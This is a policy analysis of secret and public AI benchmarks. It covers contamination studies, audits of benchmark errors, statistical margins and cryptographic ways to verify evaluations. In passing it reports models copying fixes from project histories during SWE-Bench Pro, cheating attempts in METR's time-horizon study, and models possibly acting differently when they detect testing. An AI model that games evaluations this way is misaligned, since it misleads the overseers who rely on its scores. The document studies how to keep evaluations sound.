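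The comparison only works if GSM1k and GSM8k are equally hard, so the team tried to match their difficulty. Annotators looked at three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones with the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out any problem on which the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 passed this and later checks. When 19 people who had not written any of the problems tried to pick the new one out of a group of five, they were right 21.83% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. People working under a time limit also solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones, so harder questions are unlikely to explain a model's lower score on GSM1k.

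Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Even models with large drops could do some real arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Zhang and colleagues considered two reasons why the leading models' scores held up. Their developers may have cleaned the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic that having seen the questions made no difference. The team leaned towards the second because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

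That suggests contamination matters most on tasks that a model can't yet do by itself. Remembering an answer raises a model's score only if it would otherwise have got the question wrong. Governments are mainly interested in abilities at the edge of what models can do, so the small drops in frontier models' scores in 2024 offer only limited reassurance.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect on harder problems by deliberately contaminating a small model. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six complete benchmarks, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science. The contaminated copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the clean copy. On one recent mathematics competition, the contaminated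 copy scored 40% and the clean copy 21.7%, but both scored 77.5% on an easier one.

A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%. The contaminated copy achieved more than half of the third copy's gain with about a hundredth of the data, and it scored higher than the third copy on two of the six benchmarks. However, accidental contamination would usually involve less exposure than three full repetitions of a benchmark.

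Training on a benchmark's practice questions does not have the same effect on scores as training on the test itself, according to *CleanScore* (2026), which describes a way to estimate score inflation without seeing a model's training data. It reanalysed results for 74 copies of a small open model that researchers had trained under known conditions. When the test questions had leaked, the estimated inflation was 0.187, on a scale where a perfect score is 1. When the models had trained only on the official practice questions, it was −0.012, or practically nothing.

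Not every public benchmark shows inflation. *GIM* (2026) compared public and private questions from the same benchmark for 47 models and settings. Results on the two sets had a correlation of about 0.97, and no model did suspiciously well on the public questions. The public questions may have been too new for developers to have trained on them, so a gap could still appear later. An agency could run the same check by publishing most of its tasks and holding back a matched set. Comparing results on the two would show when the public tasks had stopped measuring ability reliably.

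Another option is to generate new questions for each round of testing. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried this with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers hid parts of each question and asked the models to fill them in, since a model that has memorised a question can often supply a missing part that it couldn't work out. All three models supplied the missing parts much less often for the new questions than for those in existing benchmarks. However, the experiment measured signs of memorisation, and a model can recognise a question without scoring higher as a result.

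### A government comparison that is hard to read

CAISI ran both public and held-out programming tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, with three American models for comparison. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from real open-source Python projects, in which a model has to fix a bug or add a feature. PortBench is CAISI's own private test, in which a model rewrites a program in a different language. The scores in CAISI (2026) were:

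| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (held out) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 32 |

DeepSeek's drop could mean that contamination had inflated its public score, or just that PortBench is harder. If PortBench is harder, weaker models would fall further behind on it whether or not they had seen SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.4 mini dropped slightly more than DeepSeek, and the two tests require different kinds of work, so DeepSeek's drop alone doesn't establish contamination. Only a matched pair of tests, like GSM8k and GSM1k, could separate the two explanations.

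The choice of tests still had a large effect on the overall verdict. DeepSeek's own results put the model about two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI put it about eight months behind. CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which makes it less likely that officials picked tests on which a Chinese model did badly. Outsiders can't examine PortBench to see whether it favoured some models in another way, though CAISI said in May that it planned to publish a detailed description.

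### Frontier models had seen the answers

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had created in 2024 by filtering an older one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave contamination and faulty marking as the reasons.

To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had each task and its correct solution, and it had 15 turns to get details from the other model. A separate model then checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced either the original programmer's fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a task's identification number.

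This proves that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. If it solved all of them from memory, they added about 6 percentage points to its score on the 500 tasks. In one case, the tests required a setting that wasn't in the task description, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes. A good human programmer might know those notes too, so it isn't always clear whether a solution like this shows contamination or useful knowledge.

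Models can also find answers during the test. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, describes a June study by Cursor, the maker of a programming assistant. Cursor found that in 63% of the tasks Claude Opus 4.8 solved on SWE-Bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, the model had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web instead of working it out. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Some of that fall may come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking service Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark after it also found models copying solutions from project histories.

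An agency could prevent this kind of leak by isolating the test environment, without making the tasks secret. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) argues that a private test set deals with only one of at least five kinds of contamination. Filters that search training data for copies of test questions also have gaps. Earlier work cited in *CleanScore* found that reworded or translated questions got past a common type of filter.

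Testing models on private tasks can also expose the tasks. To test models that run on a developer's servers, Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k's questions to those servers and trust the companies not to train on them. They held back a small set of questions in case a company did train on the rest. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%, so that the questions would stay secret only as long as that was useful. CAISI avoided this exposure with DeepSeek V4 Pro because the model's weights are open and CAISI could run it on cloud hardware itself. To do the same with a closed American model, CAISI would need the developer either to hand over the weights or to make a firm promise about how it would handle the questions.

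### Errors that stay hidden

FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, illustrates the drawback of secrecy most clearly. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, which typically take a specialist several hours each, and nearly all of them are private. Value The Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors* reports that earlier estimates of the error rate were 7% to 10%.

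On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch repaired 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

Insiders found these errors. Outsiders had little chance to, because Epoch has made only twelve problems public. If someone had carefully checked twelve problems drawn at random from the original set, the chance of finding no error would have been well under 1%. But a benchmark's makers have good reason to publish examples without errors, and few outsiders would spend days checking them. FrontierMath was also less secret from OpenAI than from others, because OpenAI paid for its development and has exclusive access to part of it.

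Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of Epoch's posts, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the order of the models much the same. This matters for governments because an error that affects every model equally has little effect on a ranking but can change which models cross a fixed threshold.

Public benchmarks also contain many errors. Before releasing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and kept 500. In its later audit, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. Most often, the tests rejected correct solutions because they required a particular implementation. In other cases, they checked for features that the task description didn't mention.

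The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with, and comes to about 82 of the full 500, or 16%. But an audit that starts from a model's failures will miss many tests that are too easy to pass.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The next day an outsider published *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random tasks done with help from Claude. In many of these tasks, the tests barely checked the feature the model was supposed to build. One test required a wrong answer because the benchmark had copied a bug from the original project. Someone else who checked the whole set reported that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable and that the benchmark's maintainers never replied.

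By early July OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter first flagged 286 of them. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of those broken (27.4% of the full set), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

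| Benchmark | What outsiders could see | Who found the errors | Share found faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 problems | Epoch AI, its maker | 42% of 350 |
| SWE-bench Verified | All 500 tasks | OpenAI, its maker; others had already documented some | 59.4% of the 138 audited |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 tasks | Outsiders in February 2026; OpenAI by early July | About 30% of 731 |

These percentages don't show that secret benchmarks have more errors than public ones, because the auditors defined errors differently and a mathematics problem can go wrong in different ways from a programming task. The dates are more informative, because they show that publishing tasks gives outsiders the chance to find errors but helps only if someone looks and the benchmark's users act on the findings. Anyone could read SWE-bench Verified, yet 18 months passed between its release and OpenAI's audit.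 With SWE-Bench Pro, one person with an AI model found serious problems within a day of looking, more than four months before OpenAI withdrew its advice.

OpenAI thinks errors are now easier to find because models can inspect tasks, tests and failed attempts in detail. An agency could use the same method on a secret benchmark without showing it to anyone. The FrontierMath correction is encouraging because the owner of a mostly private test found its own mistakes, though how far off the earlier estimate had been is also a warning.

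### Which errors make a model look safer

On a test of dangerous capability, contamination usually makes a model look more dangerous than it is, while marking that rejects correct solutions makes it look safer. Suppose the threshold for concern is passing 50% of the tasks, but faulty marking makes 30% of them impossible to pass. A model would then have to solve about 71% of the sound tasks to reach the threshold, and one that could solve 65% of them would be judged safe.

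Real errors are more varied than this, as SWE-Bench Pro shows. If all the faulty tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%, yet the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some faulty tasks had tests that were too lenient, and models may have remembered or looked up the answers to others. The errors partly cancelled out, but nobody could have told by how much from the score alone.

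For a dangerous-capability test, then, secrecy protects against an error that mostly leads to too much caution, but makes it harder for outsiders to find an error that could lead to too little. That weakens the case for complete secrecy, although publishing the tasks could also teach people to do the dangerous things being tested.

### How the method changes the score

Two competent testers can run the same model on the same tasks and get very different results. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. A rule based on time horizons would have to define cheating and specify how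 to score it.

The harness, the software that presents tasks to a model and manages its work, can matter just as much. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. If a threshold fell between those scores, the choice of harness would determine whether the model crossed it. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models, but the higher score is more relevant for finding out what a determined user could do, because users can build better harnesses too.

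Smaller choices in how a test is run can also affect scores. CAISI says its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, software and the amount of text a model may produce. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses only 484 of the 500 tasks and notes a major upgrade to its software in February 2026. A rise in a model's score after that date could come from the upgrade alone.

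A good report includes these conditions. CAISI listed the limits it had set on each test, and it first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to rule out mistakes in its set-up. When it measured how easily attackers could hijack GLM-5.2, CAISI tried 31 attacks on one set of tasks, chose the one that worked best, and then measured its success on a different set, so that luck in the choice would not inflate the result. It also said that its error bars showed the standard error, an easily overlooked detail that matters because a 95% interval is about twice as wide.

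Such reporting is uncommon. *Benchmark Contamination* found that only 13% of the documents it examined stated how much effort the testers had put into drawing out the model's abilities. Its counts are rough, because outside readers who applied the same coding rules often disagreed. Even so, a published score often lacks the information another tester would need to repeat the work.

Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, as some cars' software did during emissions tests, and keeping the tasks secret doesn't prevent this.

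### A threshold of 50% and a score of 54%

Suppose an agency sets a threshold of 50% on a test of hacking ability and announces that a model scored 54%. The model seems to have crossed the line. But if the test had only 50 tasks, the model solved 27 of them, two more than half. The usual formula gives a margin of

1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 / 50) ≈ 0.14,

so the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 68%. The model's true success rate could easily be below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 45% would solve 27 or more of the 50 tasks about one time in eight.

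With 600 tasks, the same score of 54% would have an interval of about 50% to 58%, and the verdict would be fairly secure. A reader who knows the score and the threshold but not the number of tasks can't tell which of the two situations applies.

The agency also has to decide what to do about the uncertainty. It could act on the score alone, act only when it is confident that the model is above the threshold, or act whenever it can't rule this out. On a 50-task test, these policies lead to very different decisions:

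| The agency acts when | Correct answers needed out of 50 |
|---|---|
| The top of the 95% interval is above 50% | 19 |
| The score itself is above 50% | 26 |
| The bottom of the 95% interval is above 50% | 32 |

A cautious agency would act on a score of 38%, while one that wanted strong proof would wait for 64%. Both could truthfully say their threshold was 50%. Executive Order 14409 doesn't say which policy the NSA should follow, and a developer that knew only the 50% threshold couldn't predict the result.

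The formula accounts only for chance in which tasks the testers chose. The true margin would be wider if ten of the tasks were about the same piece of software. The formula also leaves out faulty tasks, weak prompts and the choice of harness, each of which can shift a score by more than 14 points.

### DualChem in practice

Scale and the American centre released DualChem in October 2026. It is held out but not classified, so it is useful for seeing how much the public can learn from a partly secret benchmark. They built it under a joint research agreement announced in February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. Its questions range from molecular design to information management.

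The results FedScoop reported don't include scores for named models, the prompts, the number of attempts at each question or a margin of error. With 600 questions, sampling error is too small to explain the gap between the typical score of about 50% and the best of about 67%. The top score probably overstates that model's ability slightly, because the best of 30 results is usually partly due to luck. Without a threshold, neither score shows whether a model is dangerous. According to FedScoop, the researchers wanted to study how much a novice could gain from using a model, but accuracy on a set of questions is only indirect evidence of that. Measuring it properly would require comparing novices with and without the model.

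An average score can also hide the most important change. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many questions in biology benchmarks no longer reveal much about what new models can do, and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks that, in theory, matter most for real-world risk. If the same is true in chemistry, a model could improve on DualChem's most worrying questions while its overall score barely moved. Scale could show whether this was happening by publishing scores for each level of difficulty, without releasing any questions.

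FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified had also gone through expert review, so the review of DualChem's questions doesn't guarantee a low error rate. Developers may also have access to the secret questions, because Scale presumably had to send them to the companies' servers to test closed models, as its researchers did with GSM1k.

### The classified tests

Outsiders can't repeat any of these studies on a classified benchmark. The GSM1k comparison needed a public test to match, and the audit of SWE-Bench Pro needed tasks that outsiders could open. The errors in FrontierMath became known because Epoch chose to look for them and announce what it found.

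Contamination is probably less of a problem for tasks that the NSA writes from scratch on its own networks. But cyber tests are often based on hacking competitions and known security holes, which people discuss at length online. CAISI built one of its cyber benchmarks from 285 challenges on a university's training platform. If the NSA also reused existing challenges, models' training data may include the original problems or their solutions even though the benchmark is secret.

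Outsiders can't use the 42% or 30% error rates from other benchmarks to estimate the classified test's error rate. The NSA may have better reviewers than Epoch, or fewer of them, since everyone who checks the tasks presumably needs a security clearance. It could run the same kind of AI-assisted review inside a classified facility and publish the number of faulty tasks without revealing any of them. Executive Order 14409 doesn't require it to do either.

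## Methods for checking a test that stays secret

Someone who reads a score from a secret benchmark may have four doubts. The agency might have changed the test after seeing the scores. The developer might have released a different model from the one it submitted. The marking might have been wrong. And even an honest, accurate test might be a poor measure of the danger that worries people. Cryptography can greatly reduce the first two doubts and somewhat reduce the third without revealing the test, but addressing the fourth requires people who can read the tasks.

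### Publishing a fingerprint before the test

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string that works as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a commitment as locking data into such a fingerprint, so that the owner can't alter the data but can reveal it later.

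Suppose the NSA wanted to prove that it had not moved its threshold to catch or spare a particular company. It could take these steps:

1. Put the tasks, the answer key, the marking rules and the threshold in one file, and add a long random number.
2. Publish the hash of the file before any developer submits a model.
3. Run the test and announce the result.
4. Release the whole file, including the random number, once the tasks are no longer sensitive.

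Anyone could then hash the file and compare the hash with the one published earlier. A match would show that the agency had finalized the test before it saw the result.

Without the random number, an outsider might be able to work out the secret from the hash. If the agency hashed only a sentence stating the threshold as a whole percentage, there would be 101 possible sentences, and a laptop could hash them all in well under a second to find the match. A 256-bit random number multiplies the possibilities by about 10⁷⁷. Individual tasks need the same protection. If CAISI had published a hash of each task in the cyber benchmark it drew from a university's training platform, without adding random numbers, an outsider could have hashed every challenge on the platform to find the ones CAISI had used.

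Hashing tasks separately lets the agency reveal one task while keeping the rest secret. The agency can hash each task with its own random number, hash the results together in pairs, and keep pairing and hashing until one string remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the agency publishes only the final string. To reveal one task out of 600, it releases the task, its random number and about ten of the intermediate hashes.

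An agency could cheat by publishing fingerprints for several versions of a test and later releasing only the version that suited it. To prevent this, it would have to announce a single fingerprint for each test. The agency could also refuse ever to release the file, and tasks about nerve agents may stay sensitive for decades. Even then, a judge or a congressional committee with the right clearances could privately check the file against the published fingerprint.

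Publishing a fingerprint, or hash, of the test file takes almost no computing, whatever the size of the model, but it proves only that the test stayed the same. FrontierMath's original problems contained errors and would still have matched their fingerprint. If an agency finds errors after a test and drops the faulty tasks, outsiders can't tell whether it dropped them because they gave an inconvenient result. The file should therefore include a rule for removing tasks. The agency could also publish a hash of the model's answers before marking them, so that outsiders could one day mark the same answers again.

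### Sealed evaluation

Even with a fingerprint, running a private test on a private model requires either giving the developer the tasks or giving the tester the weights (the model's parameters). Developers rarely agree to share weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights in readable form just to protect a benchmark.

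They propose that the two meet in a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. From these the chip derives a key, which it uses to sign a hash of the software running in the enclave, and the manufacturer's certificate shows that the signature came from a genuine chip. This is remote attestation. A test then runs roughly as follows:

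1. One party rents and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. Both parties get the signed hash and compare it with the hash of the software they expected.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the tester uploads the tasks and the testing code. Either can black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
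4. Each party reviews and approves the other's code.
5. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party they agreed on.

In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced Google DeepMind's trial of the method in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on checking AI systems, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve set of the AILuminate benchmark. The prompts covered dangers including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model on its own private prompts about harmful content in the Singaporean context. OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes the PySyft software used in the trial, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the testers couldn't see the model's weights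 and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or responses.

Trask and colleagues, most of whom work at Google or OpenMined, report no scores from the trial, so it is evidence about the method but not about Gemini's safety.

The design depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not colluding. In this trial, Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model under test, and its services also signed and verified the attestation report. Some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary, and the team couldn't inspect or restrict all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because the build uses private signing keys. An agency with classified tasks would probably insist on a different company's cloud, or on hardware in its own building.

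Even a perfect enclave leaves two of the four doubts partly open. None of the steps compares the uploaded weights with the ones Google's customers use, so a developer could upload a safer model than the one it serves. AVERI's staff marked the answers themselves after decrypting them, so the attestation doesn't cover the marks. *Attestable Audits* (2025) goes further on marking, with a prototype, tried on the open model Llama-3.1, that runs the auditor's code inside the enclave too. In this design, signed results go to a public registry where users can check them.

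The computing overhead seems low. Trask and colleagues put it at less than 5%, but they took that figure from NVIDIA and didn't measure it in their trial. Legal agreements and code review took more effort. Code review could be a problem for capability elicitation if the developer has to approve every change the testers make to their code. The trial was also limited to one H100 graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. The largest models need many processors working together, which Trask and colleagues leave for future work.

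Governments have only rehearsed this so far, apart from Singapore's part in the Gemini trial. In 2024, UK AISI tried an earlier version with Anthropic and OpenMined, using GPT-2 (a small model from 2019) and five rows of a public biology dataset. Once the model and data were in the enclave, the evaluation took less than two hours, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). The model and questions were already public, so the trial put no secrets at risk.

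CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined on 27 March 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the work should make it possible to test AI systems even when the model or the benchmark must stay confidential, including for national security reasons. But the only specific use it mentions is measuring effects such as workforce productivity, which is very different from running a classified hacking test. The announcement doesn't name a model, a benchmark or a date for a trial.

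### Proving what a model computed

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. An AI developer can use one to show that a particular language model gave a certain answer to a certain question, while keeping the model's weights private. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which serves as the model's fingerprint. It then answers the tester's question and attaches a proof, which the tester checks against the commitment. The proof relies on mathematics, so nobody has to trust a chip maker.

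The tester could check an answer by repeating the whole computation, but that would require the weights. Many of these systems use a shortcut called the sumcheck protocol. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. Suppose the developer claims that a function *g*, added up over every combination of *n* zeros and ones, comes to *v*. In the first round it sends a short formula *g*₁(*X*), which is the same sum with the first digit left open. The tester checks that

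*g*₁(0) + *g*₁(1) = *v*,

picks a random number *r*, and asks the developer to show that the remaining sum equals *g*₁(*r*). Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. At the end, the tester has to check only a single value of *g* against the commitments. If *v* is false, the developer has to send a false formula to pass the first check, and a false formula agrees with the true one at so few points that a random *r* almost always exposes it. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, calculates an error of about 2⁻¹⁰³, or one in 10³¹, for a system built on this protocol.

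Until recently, these proofs were far too slow for large models. An early system for language models, zkLLM, took about 13 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Sable, from Solberg, and FlashProve, from Anthropic and its academic and industry collaborators, were both released in November 2026 and are much faster. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the figures for FlashProve.

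| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 32 billion parameters | 400 billion, of which each token uses about 17 billion |
| Speed on one graphics processor | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | About 110 tokens a second |
| Computing compared with normal use | 41 to 50 times as much | 72 to 94 times as much |
| Size of a proof | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 19 seconds | 17 seconds |
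| Hides the weights? | No | Yes |

The two overheads aren't directly comparable because the systems used different hardware and different measures of normal use. Each of Sable's proofs also leaks a little information about the weights, and roughly 20,000 proofs would reveal them completely, so Solberg recommends Sable for open-weight models.

An overhead of 70 or 90 times is more manageable for a benchmark than for a public service, because a benchmark involves far less computing. For a test the size of DualChem, with 600 questions of 1,024 tokens each, the proofs would take about an hour and a half on one graphics processor at FlashProve's reported speed, after 39 minutes of preparation for the model. Length is the bigger obstacle, because FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time and Solberg tested Sable on up to 16,384. An agent attempting UK AISI's 32-step network attack would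 almost certainly need more than 16,384 tokens.

The proofs also cover a slightly different model from the one customers normally use. Ordinary servers use floating-point arithmetic, whose results can change with the order of the operations, so both systems replace the model with a whole-number version. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the top choice of FlashProve's whole-number model at every position. An agency would have to make the developer serve the whole-number version or accept a proof about a model that differs slightly from the product.

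Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, points out two other gaps. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token of the reply, although an optional setting checks them all by a looser standard. A truncated reply also passes as a complete one, so in a safety test a developer could cut off an answer just before the dangerous part and still supply a valid proof.

The main drawback for secret benchmarks is that the developer still sees the questions. *NanoZK* (2026) describes another of these systems, which can hide the user's input from an outside auditor but not from the company running the model. This kind of proof protects the developer's secrets but not the tester's. To protect both, an agency would still need an enclave or a firm promise from the developer.

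Marking is a separate computation, and in principle an agency could prove that it had applied a committed answer key to the model's answers and got the published score, without revealing the key or the answers. That would work for multiple-choice questions. If a second language model did the marking, the agency would need a proof for that model as well, and it couldn't prove a human expert's judgement at all. The nearest system to this is *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which Xia and colleagues describe as proving that a committed model reaches a claimed value of its training objective on inputs the auditor chooses. They list a time of 131 seconds for 13 billion parameters and 512 tokens, but they measured the operations separately on synthetic data and added up the times, so they have not yet shown a full audit of a working model that size.

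These proofs are more promising for checking what happens after a test. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the organisers of a technical meeting on the subject, notes that an auditor could use them to check whether the model now running is the one that outsiders evaluated. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests the same use, and that it also suggests regulators could use them where companies may serve only approved models.

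But matching weights don't guarantee a matching product. A proof about the weights alone couldn't have distinguished Claude Fable 5 from Claude Mythos 5, which differed only in their safeguards. The test and public versions can also have different fingerprints for a legitimate reason, such as when a developer retrains a model to remove its refusals before handing it to testers. The developer could in principle prove how it got from one version to the other. Xia and colleagues list a system that proves individual steps of a light form of retraining on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, taking two to four minutes per step.

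### Letting other people look

An agency can also let a few trusted outsiders read the test, with security clearances if it is classified. They could check the tasks and answer key, re-mark a sample of answers, and publish a short opinion that doesn't reveal the test's contents. The public would have to trust their competence and independence, and finding enough cleared experts in chemistry or hacking would take time and money. Specialists from other agencies can join CAISI's tests, but they aren't independent, because they work for the government whose test they would be checking. One proposal would give the job to federally funded research centres.

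A second government could rerun the test. For a true replication, its team would have to get its own result before seeing the first one, and a joint report doesn't show whether that happened. The team could use the same tasks, which would catch mistakes in running and marking them, or write new tasks for the same danger, which would also show whether the result depended on the original questions. Writing new tasks costs more but reveals fewer secrets, since the governments have to share only a definition of the danger and their results. The model's size makes little difference if the developer gives both governments access.

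No government seems to have published a replication of another's secret benchmark. The international network has not gone beyond discussing common methods. CAISI hosted members in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST reported a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations two months later. It would be valuable to know if two allied governments' tests of the same model disagreed, as OpenAI's and UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra seemed to.

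Releasing a sample of the tasks would let anyone look for errors, provided the agency doesn't pick the sample. It could first publish the fingerprint of the whole set, then use a later lottery draw to choose which tasks to reveal. If 10% of 600 tasks were faulty, a random sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one faulty task, though outsiders would still have to recognise the fault. Some tasks are too dangerous to release, and if they were left out of the draw, the sample would represent only the rest.

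Agencies can share tasks more freely once they stop using them. A cyber task loses most of its danger once everyone has fixed the security hole, and there is little reason to keep a benchmark secret when every leading model passes it. Publishing the retired tasks with the models' old answers would let researchers recalculate earlier scores and see how often the agency was wrong. However, writing replacements is expensive, and the check comes too late for a company whose release the agency has already delayed. Agencies could probably never publish some biological and chemical tasks.

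A standard for public reports requires much less of an agency, because the agency can describe its method without revealing any tasks. The main American attempt at such a standard is AI 800-2, NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmark tests. NIST took comments on the initial public draft until 31 March 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared. Compliance with a final version would be voluntary. In a comment on the draft, researchers at Princeton University argued that evaluators should make a system's reliability a main object of testing, alongside its accuracy.

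Such a standard could fix many problems in developers' own reports. *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims in public documents from 12 model developers and found that readers could directly verify only 21% of them from the information provided. The most common obstacles were ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test, and lack of access to what the testers had used. Better reporting would fix the first two, but the third is unavoidable for a secret benchmark unless the agency also uses one of the other methods.

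### Which doubts each method settles

| Method | Was the test changed? | Was this the model later released? | Was the scoring right? | Does the test measure the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint published in advance | Settled once someone can check the file | Only for open weights, with a fingerprint of the model | Only if the answers are in a committed file that people can later mark | No |
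| Sealed evaluation | Settled for everything in the signed record | Only if the public service can prove it runs the same model | Only for marking inside the enclave | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Only with a commitment to the tasks | Settled for weights, not for filters around them | In principle, for fixed answers | No |
| Cleared assessors | Yes, if they can check an earlier fingerprint | Only with access to the public version | Yes, for the answers they mark again | They can judge |
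| Second government | Not by itself | Only if it tests the public version | Yes, if it marks independently | Better evidence if it writes its own tasks |
| Random sample of tasks | Only for the sample, with an earlier fingerprint | No | Only for the sample, if the answers come out too | Outsiders can judge the sample |
| Retired tasks | Yes, with an earlier fingerprint | No | Yes, but late, if the answers come out too | Outsiders can judge, but late |
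| Reporting standard | No | Only identifies the version tested | Describes the marking without checking it | Can make the tester explain its choice |

None of the three cryptographic methods can show whether a test measures a model's ability to help someone make a weapon, because they check only whether files match and whether a computer followed its instructions. Whether a model that answers 67% of chemistry questions correctly could help a novice make a weapon depends on what novices already know, what they get wrong, and how much of the work happens at a laboratory bench. An agency could commit to 600 irrelevant questions, run them in a flawless enclave and prove every answer, and still not learn whether the model could provide that help.

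Experts can disagree about whether a test's tasks are relevant even after reading all of them, so assessors won't remove this doubt entirely. But they can ask for evidence, such as a trial with novices. They have little published guidance to work from. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which sets out the international network's advice on automated tests, doesn't cover how to build a new evaluation.

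The methods have very different requirements, so an agency needn't adopt them together. The NSA could publish a fingerprint of its benchmark and threshold before the next test without declassifying either. Recruiting cleared assessors would take longer, but they could start by reviewing the tasks. Sealing a frontier model in an enclave is harder and could wait until the hardware is ready.

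## Theory of disclosure, and the example of bank stress tests

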